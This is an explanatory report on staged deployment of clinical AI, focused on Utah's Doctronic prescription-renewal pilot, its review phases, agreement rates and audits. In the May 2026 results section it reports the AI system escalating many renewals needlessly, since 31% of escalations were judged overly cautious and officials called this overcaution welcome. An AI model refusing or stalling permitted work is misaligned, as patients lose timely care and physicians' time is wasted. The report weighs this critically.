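# Staged deployment of clinical AI: agreement thresholds, physician review and sampling audits

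## How a clinical AI system is given independence in stages

Staged deployment introduces an artificial intelligence (AI) system into medical care by gradually letting it act on its own. In the early phases, a clinician checks every decision before it can affect a patient. Later, clinicians check decisions after they have taken effect, and eventually they check only a sample. Hospitals, companies and regulators have used versions of staged deployment for prescription renewals, chest X-ray reports and skin cancer referrals. Whether a system moves to the next phase often depends on its agreement rate, the share of reviewed AI decisions that the reviewing clinician would also have made.

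*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) justifies the staged approach by arguing that autonomy in healthcare has to follow from accumulated evidence and real review outcomes, and even then should cover only clearly defined uses under continued supervision. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) guide *Implementing AI in Healthcare* reserves switching a tool on everywhere on the same day for simple, urgently needed tools in organisations that are ready for them, because a fault then reaches every user at once. Staging limits the damage from a fault, but it takes longer and requires many hours of clinicians' work.

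### Why a good score on past records is not enough

Developers usually test a system on old records kept out of its training data. The patients, equipment and routines in the clinic where the system is used can differ from those in the records.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto to predict, from ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys, which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On past images it reached an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The team then ran the model on 523 kidneys from new patients, without showing the results to the treating clinicians, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged every kidney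 as obstructed, but only 136 were.

Most of the problem came from the file format, because the old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them to the model, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 on a further 711 kidneys. The team had first suspected differences between the patients, since the new infants were younger (35 weeks old on average, against 61) and their obstructions were more often on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. More testing on the archive would not have exposed the problem, because every archived image was a JPEG.

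A test set of 500 requests will probably contain no example of a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 2,000. It also doesn't show how the tool will work with real users. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA, Angus, Khera and colleagues point out that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting. They mention a sepsis alert that went into use without prior peer-reviewed evaluation, then missed many cases and raised many false alarms.

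### The phases, followed through one refill request

Ruth, an invented patient, is 61 and takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. She asks an AI system to renew it for 90 days. The system confirms her identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle and asks about side effects. Ruth says her lips swelled up twice last month and blames a new toothpaste. Such swelling is a known and occasionally dangerous reaction to lisinopril, and a careful physician would stop the drug. The system approves the renewal. This is a false approval, which means the AI system approved or cleared a case that should have been stopped or referred.

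Ruth's request follows the process in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions. The document is a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract under which Utah suspends enforcement of named rules for a company during a supervised trial. What happens to her request depends on the phase in which it arrives.

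The usual first phase is shadow running, also called silent running or a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, defines it as running a frozen system (one that nobody alters during the test) on live clinical data while its predictions are hidden from clinicians and don't affect care. The system's approval of Ruth's renewal is only logged. Her doctor's office handles the request as usual, so the system's mistake cannot affect her care. If her doctor asks about the swelling and stops the lisinopril, comparing the log with her chart reveals the false approval.

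Another advantage of shadow running, easily lost in the later phases, is that the doctor decides without knowing the machine's answer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, kept the AI output hidden partly to rule out automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. However, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review which found that shadow trials have no formal guidelines and that some measured things of no clinical use.

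The next stage is pre-issuance review, in which a clinician checks each AI decision before it takes effect. Ruth's approval now goes to a physician, who can stop it before it reaches the pharmacy. The remark about her lips should be enough to make a physician who reads the whole conversation stop the approval, but it is easier to miss when the physician has forty approvals to get through and each arrives already marked as appropriate. It also matters whether the check is compulsory. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which classifies 8,532 registered studies, separates protocols that require human review from those in which a clinician merely keeps authority over the outcome.

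Under the Doctronic agreement, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a physician, and patients can ask for a human at any point. The system must also escalate a case, meaning hand it to a human clinician, when it detects conflicting information or signs of a complication from the medicine.

In the third phase, retrospective review of every case, the approval goes straight to the pharmacy and a physician reads the file afterwards. Only the pharmacist and Ruth can now stop the error before she takes the tablets, and the pharmacist has probably not seen the conversation. The review protects her better the sooner it happens. A physician who reads the file that evening can phone her before she collects the prescription, but three weeks later the physician can only limit the harm.

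In a sampling audit, physicians review a randomly chosen fraction of the decisions that the system made without prior human checking. Doctronic's agreement sets this fraction at 5–10% of renewals each month. At 5%, any given renewal has a 95% chance of going unreviewed. A random sample can show how often the system errs across all its patients, but it is unlikely to catch an error in any one patient's renewal.

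The remaining type is the incident-driven audit, which starts with an event such as a complaint, an injury or a missed diagnosis. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Utah's second prescription pilot, run by the psychiatric company Legion Health, uses it alongside sampling in the last phase. In Ruth's case, the audit might begin when her throat swells and she goes to an emergency department. That is too late for her, but it may protect the next patient. It also depends on somebody connecting the event with the renewal. If the emergency doctor also blames the toothpaste, nobody will review the renewal. If somebody does make the connection, clinicians can then carry out a look-back review, re-examining a patient's earlier results after a serious finding to see whether they missed something. They might find that Ruth had mentioned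 swelling at her previous renewal.

### What the agreement rate hides

The table shows invented results for 1,000 renewal requests, with a physician's judgement on each.

| | Physician would have approved | Physician would have stopped or referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI approved | 940 | 20 (false approvals) | 960 |
| AI escalated | 10 (needless escalations) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

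The system and the physician agree on 970 of 1,000 requests, an agreement rate of 97%. However, the system approved 20 of the 50 requests the physician would have stopped, so it missed 40% of the cases the check exists to catch. The other 10 disagreements were needless escalations, requests the system referred to a clinician although it could safely have approved them. These took some physician time and delayed the patients. The agreement rate gives both kinds of error the same weight, although wrong approvals are more serious.

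The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks Doctronic for separate agreement rates on accepted and denied requests. If escalations in the table are treated as denials, the rates are 97.9% for approvals (940 of 960) and 75% for escalations (30 of 40), which are much more informative than the combined figure. Kwong and colleagues also decided beforehand which error mattered more. They set their cut-off to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because a missed obstruction would be particularly harmful.

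A high agreement rate can also come from the mix of cases. A system that approved every request in the table without reading it would agree with the physician 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement that two judges would reach if each kept to their usual approval rate and ignored the individual case. The system approves 96% of requests and the physician 95%. By chance, they would both approve 91.2% of requests (0.96 × 0.95) and both stop 0.2% (0.04 × 0.05), for a total agreement of 91.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.65, which means the system achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. The system that approves everything has a kappa of zero.

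The table is still needed alongside kappa. With 10 false approvals and 20 needless escalations, instead of 20 and 10, kappa would be the same but the system would be a good deal safer.

Physicians also disagree among themselves. An AI's 97% agreement rate with physicians is impressive if two physicians reading the same files agree 94% of the time, but worrying if they agree 99.5% of the time. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies in its pilots to publish how often the AI and reviewers disagree, beside a measured rate of disagreement between humans.

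### Agreement, correctness and benefit

Even a perfect agreement rate shows only that a clinician would have done the same thing. Suppose that Ruth's lips never swelled, but that a blood test at another clinic last month found far too much potassium, which lisinopril can make worse. She truthfully reports that she had a test and heard nothing more. The system wrongly approves the renewal, and so does the physician who reads the conversation. A second reviewer with the same file would not help, because the test result is in a record that none of them has opened. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record, and weighs the advantages against how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions themselves.

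Disagreement with a clinician does not prove that the AI system erred. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI better in 36.1% of them. Agreement on the treatment plan in the same study was 99.2%, so the rate also depends on which part of the decision is compared. A company's study of its own product is weak evidence of quality, but this one shows why someone has to examine the disagreements as well as count them.

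A third question is whether the patient benefits. A safe renewal can still leave Ruth on a drug that no longer controls her blood pressure. The Utah Medical Board (2026) warned in a letter about the Doctronic pilot that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years. Agreement rates would not reveal this problem if the reviewing physician would also have renewed the drug. *AI as an intervention* therefore argues for judging an AI system like a treatment, by its effect on patient outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial, though such trials are expensive. Angus and colleagues found that most current standards for AI in healthcare focus on safety or procedural compliance and omit improved outcomes.

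The gap can also favour the system. Participants in a November 2025 workshop on autonomous care, held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), wanted comparisons with the care that patients really receive. For many, that means poor access or no treatment. If Ruth's alternative is to run out of tablets, a system somewhat worse than a good physician could still improve her health. The participants, too, wanted the benchmarks to be clinical outcomes, such as the time taken to control blood pressure.

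### What a gate needs

A gate is the point at which someone decides whether a system may move to a phase with less review. It needs a pass mark, set before the results come in. When the gate measures the agreement rate, the pass mark is called the agreement threshold. The Utah Department of Commerce states a threshold for Legion Health of more than 98% over the first 250 requests. The Doctronic agreement lists agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but gives no threshold.

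An agreement rate means little unless the reader knows which cases it covers. In the table above, agreement is 97.0% for all requests but 97.9% for approvals, so a system held to a 97.5% threshold would fail on the first measure and pass on the second. The rule has to define which cases count, over what period, and how to treat requests that patients abandon halfway.

A specific person or office must also be responsible for deciding whether the system has met the threshold. A company that employs the reviewers, counts their agreements and declares the threshold met is assessing its own work. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) calls for named clinical and technical owners at each transition, preset acceptance criteria and a written list of unresolved risks. It also says that success in silent running does not by itself justify switching a system on.

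Finally, a gate must also be able to return a system to an earlier stage. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025), which is not about medicine, describes a simple version. A human decides each task without seeing the AI's answer, and every disagreement counts as a task that needs a human. If the share of remaining tasks falls below a target, the developers return to the first step and rebuild. In a clinic, a run of false approvals or a new version of the model could send a system from sampling back to pre-issuance review. It is hard to say how often this happens, because *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. Utah can prescribe further safeguards for Doctronic, demand a corrective plan or end the agreement at any time. It could therefore order a return to full review, but the agreement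 doesn't specify any result that would require it to do so.

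## Doctronic in Utah: the three review phases and the first results

Doctronic has offered a free AI chat for health questions since September 2023 and charges $39 for video visits with physicians. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses physicians and pharmacists. Under the agreement, Doctronic's AI system may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a dose.

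The service opened in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Physicians were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so it was premature for Politico, which the article cites, to describe the service as the first known American effort to rely solely on AI for renewals.

Doctronic chose prescription renewals because clinicians often grant them without speaking to the patient. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic also said that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, so a patient who needs a renewal may wait weeks for an appointment and run out of tablets.

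### What Utah waived and what it left in force

The waiver mainly concerns licensing. The Division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI system authorises a renewal, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It also accepted the system's questions to the patient in place of some of a telehealth provider's duties, such as taking a history. It excused Doctronic from having to produce a medical record for each patient and make it available to them, but the company must log every decision the system makes.

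Under a separate clause, the Division will not discipline a Doctronic physician for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI system decided, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this physician as the prescriber of record, who remains accountable for the order. Once pre-issuance review ends, however, this physician may not have read the patient's file.

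Anyone harmed by the system keeps the right to sue and every other legal remedy under the agreement, which also leaves the laws on privacy, data security and disclosure unchanged. Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies that arise from the pilot. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company has malpractice insurance holding the AI system to the same standard as a physician.

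The outcome of a lawsuit is less clear. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability when a prescribing error injures a patient. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and proposed deleting the clause.

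Utah can waive only its own rules. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, July 2026) reported that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on restraint by the FDA, which did not sign the agreement.

### One request, from login to pharmacy

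Suppose that Ruth, the invented patient from the previous section, asks Doctronic to renew her lisinopril. The drug has to be on the formulary, the list of medicines the system may renew. The signed version has 192 entries, including lisinopril. It excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. Outside physicians and pharmacists reviewed the list before launch and had several riskier drugs removed.

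Ruth first creates an account and proves who she is through an outside identity service. The check must meet a federal standard for confirming identity remotely, and it stops a patient from opening several accounts to collect several refills. The agreement requires Doctronic to pay for the check. However, Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that Doctronic was charging patients $4 per renewal, which the company said covered identity verification and retrieving records. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* now lists renewals as free.

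She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug, the dose and the name, and matches the name to her verified identity. If it cannot, it tells her it is unable to help and gives her an email address for technical support. No clinician sees the request, so agreement rates between the system and physicians probably exclude these cases.

Next, the system queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. If Ruth photographed her old bottle but her doctor doubled her dose last month, the newer prescription should appear there, and the system must escalate the request to a clinician licensed in Utah.

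The medical questions come last. The system confirms what Ruth takes and why, then asks whether the drug is working, whether she has new side effects and what other medicines or supplements she uses. It also asks about allergies, symptoms linked to the drug, recent changes in her health and whether she has had the recommended blood tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines and raise no safety concern, the system approves the renewal for the pharmacy she chooses. Otherwise, it escalates the case.

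Almost everything in that assessment comes from Ruth. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy contrasts the Surescripts record with a full health record. The Surescripts record shows what a pharmacy supplied, while a full health record may contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings and hospital discharge notes. If a hospital doctor told Ruth to stop taking lisinopril and she misunderstood, her prescription could still look active in Surescripts.

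The Office defends the pilot by comparing it with ordinary renewals, in which a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests while paying little attention to recent tests. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The Office also concedes in its memorandum that the comparison is weak. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them, and missing history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals treat.

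### The three phases in the signed agreement

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests approved; agreement with physicians; technical success in sending prescriptions |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, retrospectively | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
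| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month; analysis of escalated cases each quarter; annual review of performance and outcomes | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

In phases one and two, the physicians must judge not only the final answer but also the accuracy of the medication history, the screening for drug interactions, and the quality of the questions and reasoning about symptoms. A system can reach the right decision after a poor interview. If it didn't ask Ruth about other medicines and she happened to take none, the renewal would be safe, but the same omission could harm a patient who does take them.

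The first 250 patients are enough to expose a common fault but too few to rule out an uncommon one. A statistical rule of thumb is that when no error appears in a number of cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about three divided by that number. If no dangerous error appears in the first 250 patients, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 83. If none appears in all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it could still be as high as about 1 in 417. A dangerous error that affects one patient in 2,000 has a 12% chance of appearing in phase one and a 46% chance by the end of phase two.

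The agreement sets no deadline for the retrospective reviews in phase two. The state's letter to its medical licensing board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), mentions review "soon after the prescription is issued", which could mean within an hour or within a week.

Phase three would detect rare errors very slowly. With physicians reading 5% of renewals, an error that occurs once in 2,000 renewals would appear in the sample about once every 40,000 renewals, on average. The agreement describes the selection method only as "a structured sampling approach", while the Utah Division of Professional Licensing promises random sampling. Random sampling prevents Doctronic from choosing easy cases, but sampling renewals of riskier drugs more heavily might find more errors for the same amount of work.

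Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation, including those for renewals that no physician reads, and flag dangerous interactions or signs that a patient is getting worse. But the model reviews the same conversation as the system it is checking, so it cannot detect a blood test that the patient never mentioned.

The system may also change between phases. The agreement provides for regular updates to its clinical guidelines and for using patient outcomes in further training. Such improvements are desirable, but the version running in phase three may differ from the one physicians checked in phase one. The agreement does not require an updated system to go back to pre-issuance review. TechTarget reports a similar warning from Mello that vendors make significant changes to a tool after its adoption without the original degree of scrutiny.

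### Benchmarks without a pass mark

The agreement uses the word "benchmark" for each measure in the table's last column but sets no target for any of them. Under the signed terms, the number of patients determines when each phase begins. The 251st patient would enter phase two even if physicians had agreed with the system only 60% of the time, unless the Office intervened.

Several of the measures would be poor gates even with numerical thresholds. A high approval rate might mean that patients are healthy and their requests simple, or that the system misses warning signs. Speed and satisfaction are similarly ambiguous. If the system renews Ruth's lisinopril in two minutes despite her swollen lips, she will probably still give the service a good score. In phase one, only the agreement rate bears directly on clinical quality, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not set a separate limit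 on false approvals.

State officials have since described stricter conditions for leaving phase one. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing said in an April letter that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, and that physicians analyse each disagreement and score its risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says Doctronic needs its approval to leave phase one. This makes a named office responsible for the decision, which the patient count alone did not do. However, "consistent safety" has no published numeric threshold, so outsiders cannot tell in advance which results would pass. The Office's general guidance says clinical pilots ordinarily have to meet a numeric agreement rate, as Legion Health's must, but Doctronic's signed agreement contains no such rate.

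### Conflicting accounts of the phases

The signed agreement ends phase one after 250 patients in total, but in January 2026 Becker's Hospital Review and Medical Economics reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's list of contract changes, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, while under the amended rule each medication group advances separately once pharmacies have filled 250 of its prescriptions. The list gives no date for the change, so the press may have been describing an amendment or a practice that Doctronic had already adopted.

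The new rule requires much more evidence. The formulary sorts its drugs into nine groups, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and eye medicines. If the Office means these groups, physicians would check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole formulary left phase one. Good results with allergy tablets could no longer count towards ending the review of blood pressure drugs.

A drug could still be released based mainly on checks of another drug in the same group. Aspirin is grouped with apixaban, a much stronger anti-clotting drug that can cause serious bleeding. If 240 of the first 250 prescriptions were for aspirin, the group would reach its total with only ten checks on apixaban and the other drugs combined. Requiring a minimum number of checks for each high-risk drug would prevent this. The total also now counts filled prescriptions instead of patients, so a patient with three medicines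 can count three times, and a request that the physician stops does not count at all.

The sources also conflict on phase two. The agreement requires retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but press reports in August 2026 described a 10% sample. The agreement is the better authority, and the Office's list of amendments includes no reduction in phase-two review. The reports may have confused phase two with phase three, where 10% is the upper end of the monthly sample. If Utah did agree to a 10% sample, physicians would review about 100 cases instead of 1,000. Finding no dangerous errors would then rule out only rates above 3%, compared with 0.3% under the signed terms.

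### The results published in May 2026

In May, Utah released results from the first five months. TechTarget reports that the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example when the patient needed new laboratory work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result to confirm that the renewal was safe. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

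The next table shows these percentages as counts per 1,000 requests, on the assumption that a physician who called an escalation "overly cautious" would have renewed the prescription.

| | Physician would have renewed | Physician would not have renewed on this information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

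The AI system and the physicians agree on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or about 85%. Chance agreement, calculated as in the previous section, is 0.606 (0.72 × 0.742 + 0.28 × 0.258), so kappa is:

(0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) = 0.61

This is close to the 0.65 in the previous section's invented example, although agreement there was 97%. The physicians in that example would have held back only 5% of requests, compared with about 26% for Doctronic's physicians. Doctronic's system agreed with its physicians more often than the 74% that a system approving every request would have achieved.

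The assumption about "overly cautious" has a large effect on the estimates. A physician might have used the phrase when the system should have asked one more question before deciding. If the physicians would not have renewed any of those 87 prescriptions on the information they had, overall agreement would rise to about 94% and kappa to about 0.85. The real value could lie anywhere between the two estimates. An extra column in the state's data with the physician's final decision on each escalated request would show where.

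The most important cell for safety contains the 65 recommended renewals that the physicians would not have approved as they stood. These were a quarter of all the requests the physicians would have held back. Not all 65 were necessarily false approvals, because a laboratory result might have shown that many were safe. Review before issuance allowed physicians to ask for the missing result before a prescription went to the pharmacy. In phase two, all 65 prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy before a physician asked for it.

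State officials have described the system as generally overcautious, and the Office's data sheet called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The figures only partly support that description. On the assumption used in the table, the system made 87 needless escalations and 65 recommendations that a physician questioned, so its errors leaned towards caution by a fairly small margin. Overcaution with some patients also doesn't protect others, because a system can send healthy people to a physician for mentioning a harmless headache and still renew a drug for somebody whose kidney test is two years out of date.

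Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small, which also makes the percentages less certain. If it contained 250 requests, the 91% agreement would be based on 180 recommended renewals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. With only 100 requests, the interval would widen to between 82% and 96%. These intervals account for chance but not for changes in the patients. The first people to try an AI prescription service may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than those who come later.

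### When physicians disagree with each other

Fierce Healthcare also reports that either the first physician or a second one agreed with the AI system in 97% of the recommended renewals. This means that out of every 100 recommendations, the first physician questioned nine, a second physician would have accepted six of those, and neither would have accepted the other three.

This is useful evidence that many of the disagreements were matters of judgement, but it is also a generous way to score the system. Since nobody rechecked the 91 cases that the first physician had accepted, a second opinion on the nine questioned cases could only raise the total. A third physician who accepted two of the three remaining cases would raise the figure to 99% without any improvement in the AI system.

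The physicians also disagreed with each other on at least six of every 100 recommendations, so their agreement was at most 94%. If the second physicians were as strict as the first, they would also have questioned nine of the 100, made up of the three that both physicians questioned and six of the 91 that the first physician accepted. The two physicians would then agree on 88 cases, 85 to renew and three to hold back. The AI system's 91% agreement with one physician would therefore be slightly higher than the agreement between two physicians.

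State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that state officials prepared for the medical licensing board, makes the same comparison in words, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but matching the physicians' rate of agreement is a low bar if they often disagreed. If two reviewers often disagree about whether Ruth needs a potassium test before her next refill, the AI system can look as good as a physician even though the comparison doesn't show whether she needs the test.

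The physicians usually objected because they wanted more information, and clinicians differ in how recent a laboratory result they expect before renewing a drug. A written rule, such as requiring a kidney test within the past year for a given medicine, would probably remove many of these disputes and give the AI system a definite standard to meet. For cases that no rule covers, a fairer test would have a second physician review a random sample of all the files, including those the first physician accepted, without seeing the AI system's recommendation or the first physician's answer.

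### Company physicians as judges

The physicians who supplied the May figures work for Doctronic, as Fierce Healthcare points out, and the company needs good results to move to a cheaper phase and to sell the service in other states. Even an honest reviewer has many small opportunities to be lenient, particularly when deciding whether a missing laboratory result matters. The physicians were also reviewing recommendations that the system had already made, which leaves room for automation bias. An overworked physician would probably agree with the system more often than an attentive one.

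Doctronic also rated the seriousness of the disagreements on a published medical risk scale. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that all the analysed cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the Office of a serious safety incident. The absence of serious incidents is expected when a physician approves every prescription first, so it is little evidence of how the system would perform alone. The risk ratings are more informative, but they too came from the company. If they include needless escalations, which rarely endanger anyone, the average disagreement will also look milder than the average questionable approval.

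The state has started an independent evaluation, and its slides list third-party validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements to the pilot. An auditor who recounts Doctronic's spreadsheets can find arithmetic mistakes and missing cases. But to detect leniency, outside physicians would have to read the original conversations and make their own decisions, preferably before seeing what the AI system and the company's physicians had decided.

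### The earlier study of 500 urgent-care cases

Before the pilot, the main evidence for the system was a 99.2% match on treatment plans in Doctronic's own urgent-care study. The study's authors include the company's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. Becker's Hospital Review repeated the figure in its report on the launch, where readers could easily mistake it for a result about prescription renewals.

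The study tested urgent care, which is a different task from renewing a prescription. An urgent-care patient arrives with a new complaint, such as a sore throat, which the clinician must diagnose and treat. Ruth already has a diagnosis and a treatment, so her renewal depends on whether anything has changed since her doctor prescribed the drug, including changes she may not have noticed, such as declining kidney function. Good performance in urgent care is some evidence of medical knowledge, but it does not show that the system can recognise when an old prescription has become unsafe.

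The match on treatment plans may also have been fairly easy to achieve. The leading diagnoses differed in 95 of the 500 cases (19%), but the plans differed in only four (0.8%). So in at least 91 cases, the AI system and the clinician disagreed about the most likely illness but had matching plans. This can be medically reasonable, because two viral infections may both be treated with rest and fluids, but it makes a matching plan a weak test of the reasoning behind it.

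When physicians checked the system on real renewals, they agreed with 91% of its recommendations. This figure is not directly comparable with the higher percentage, but it is the better guide to how the system performs on renewals, the task Utah has authorised. Neither figure supports Oskowitz's statement to Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", because neither study compared patient harm under the AI with harm under human doctors.

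### Still in phase one

The most recent accounts all place the pilot in phase one. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing confirmed this in April 2026, when it turned down the licensing board's request to suspend the programme. After the May results, Doctronic's chief executive, Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that physicians were still "in the loop". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the amended rule for entering phase two in its list of contract changes but does not name any medication group that has met it. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots.

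Because progress has been slow, the phase in which a physician checks the AI system's decisions before they reach the pharmacy has lasted longer than the original plan suggested. Utah has also had to wait longer for the evidence it set out to collect. In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it had no robust data on benefits, because it had scheduled most of the outcome measures for later phases. It had only anecdotes about round-the-clock access, support in several languages and convenience for pharmacists. A year spent entirely in phase one would not show whether patients take their medicines more regularly, or how often the system makes a harmful mistake when nobody checks its decision first.

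The 12-month agreement ends in late October 2026 unless the Office extends it. The signed text allows one extension of up to a year, while the Office's current guidance allows two. If the pilot ends, Doctronic has 30 days to submit a final report covering any harm to users, complaints and legal action. The Office must also report its findings to the Utah Legislature before 30 November each year.

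## How complaints, outside tests and a licensing board changed the Doctronic pilot

The three phases of the Doctronic pilot set in advance when physicians review the AI system's work. Problems can also surface at other times, through a patient's complaint, a security researcher or a critic who reads the contract. In the spring of 2026, Utah faced several such challenges and changed parts of the pilot while physicians were still checking every renewal. None of the changes followed a reported injury to a patient.

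### What Doctronic has to report

Doctronic must send the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy a monthly report. It gives the number of requests the AI system accepted and denied, the number in each group that physicians reviewed, and the agreement rates. It also covers complaints, trends that the company's physicians have noticed, and excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with personal details removed. The excerpts are state officials' only regular chance to judge the system's work for themselves, but they can leave out important details. If an excerpt showed Ruth's drug and dose but not her remark about swollen lips, the renewal would look sound.

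A separate clause requires Doctronic to report any user complaint it learns of and any known adverse health outcome resulting from a renewal. The clause sets no deadline, so Doctronic could arguably wait until the next monthly report to disclose a serious injury. It also doesn't cover harm from a wrongly refused renewal. If the system wrongly refused Ruth a renewal and she had a stroke after running out of tablets, Doctronic would have to tell the state only if somebody complained.

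Patients can also complain directly to the state, which matters because a company has little incentive to look for complaints about itself. Before the system discusses a renewal, Doctronic must give the patient a phone number or web address for complaints to the Office, and the patient must acknowledge it.

Both routes depend on someone linking the harm to the renewal. Suppose that, once the system works without prior review, its errors seriously harm one patient in 2,000. If doctors suspect the renewal in half of those cases, and half of those suspicions reach Doctronic or the state, there will be one report per 8,000 patients on average. The chance of no reports in the first 1,000 patients would be 88%, so an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, even when everyone reports honestly.

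### What the state can do in response

If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the Office finds the plan inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the Division of Professional Licensing can take ordinary enforcement action. Because this procedure requires a breach, the Office would have to use its other powers if a patient were harmed while Doctronic was meeting every term.

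The Office can prescribe further safeguards, and its director can approve written amendments to Doctronic's safety protocol after consulting the Division. The Office can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic loses its protection from enforcement as soon as it receives notice. The agreement has no separate clause for temporary suspension, but the Office could probably impose a suspension as a safeguard.

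### The first reports and an outside security test

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and found them in substantial compliance with the contract. It had also received some customer support questions unrelated to safety and passed them to Doctronic. The main safety evidence at that point was the company's own risk ratings of disagreements, described in the previous section.

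In March, outside security researchers reported weaknesses in Doctronic's public chatbot under deliberate misuse, although Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) noted that Utah's renewal system has some additional safeguards. The Office concluded that these safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. It mentioned no change to the pilot in response to the findings. That position is reasonable while a physician reads every request, but it doesn't fully address people who deliberately misuse the system, who were the focus of the test. The state would need a stronger response to the findings before it allowed renewals to go straight to pharmacies.

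### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, made up largely of physicians and physician assistants, advises the state on medical licensing. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share the pilot's benchmark results with the state medical board, but the board learned of the pilot only after the service had gone live.

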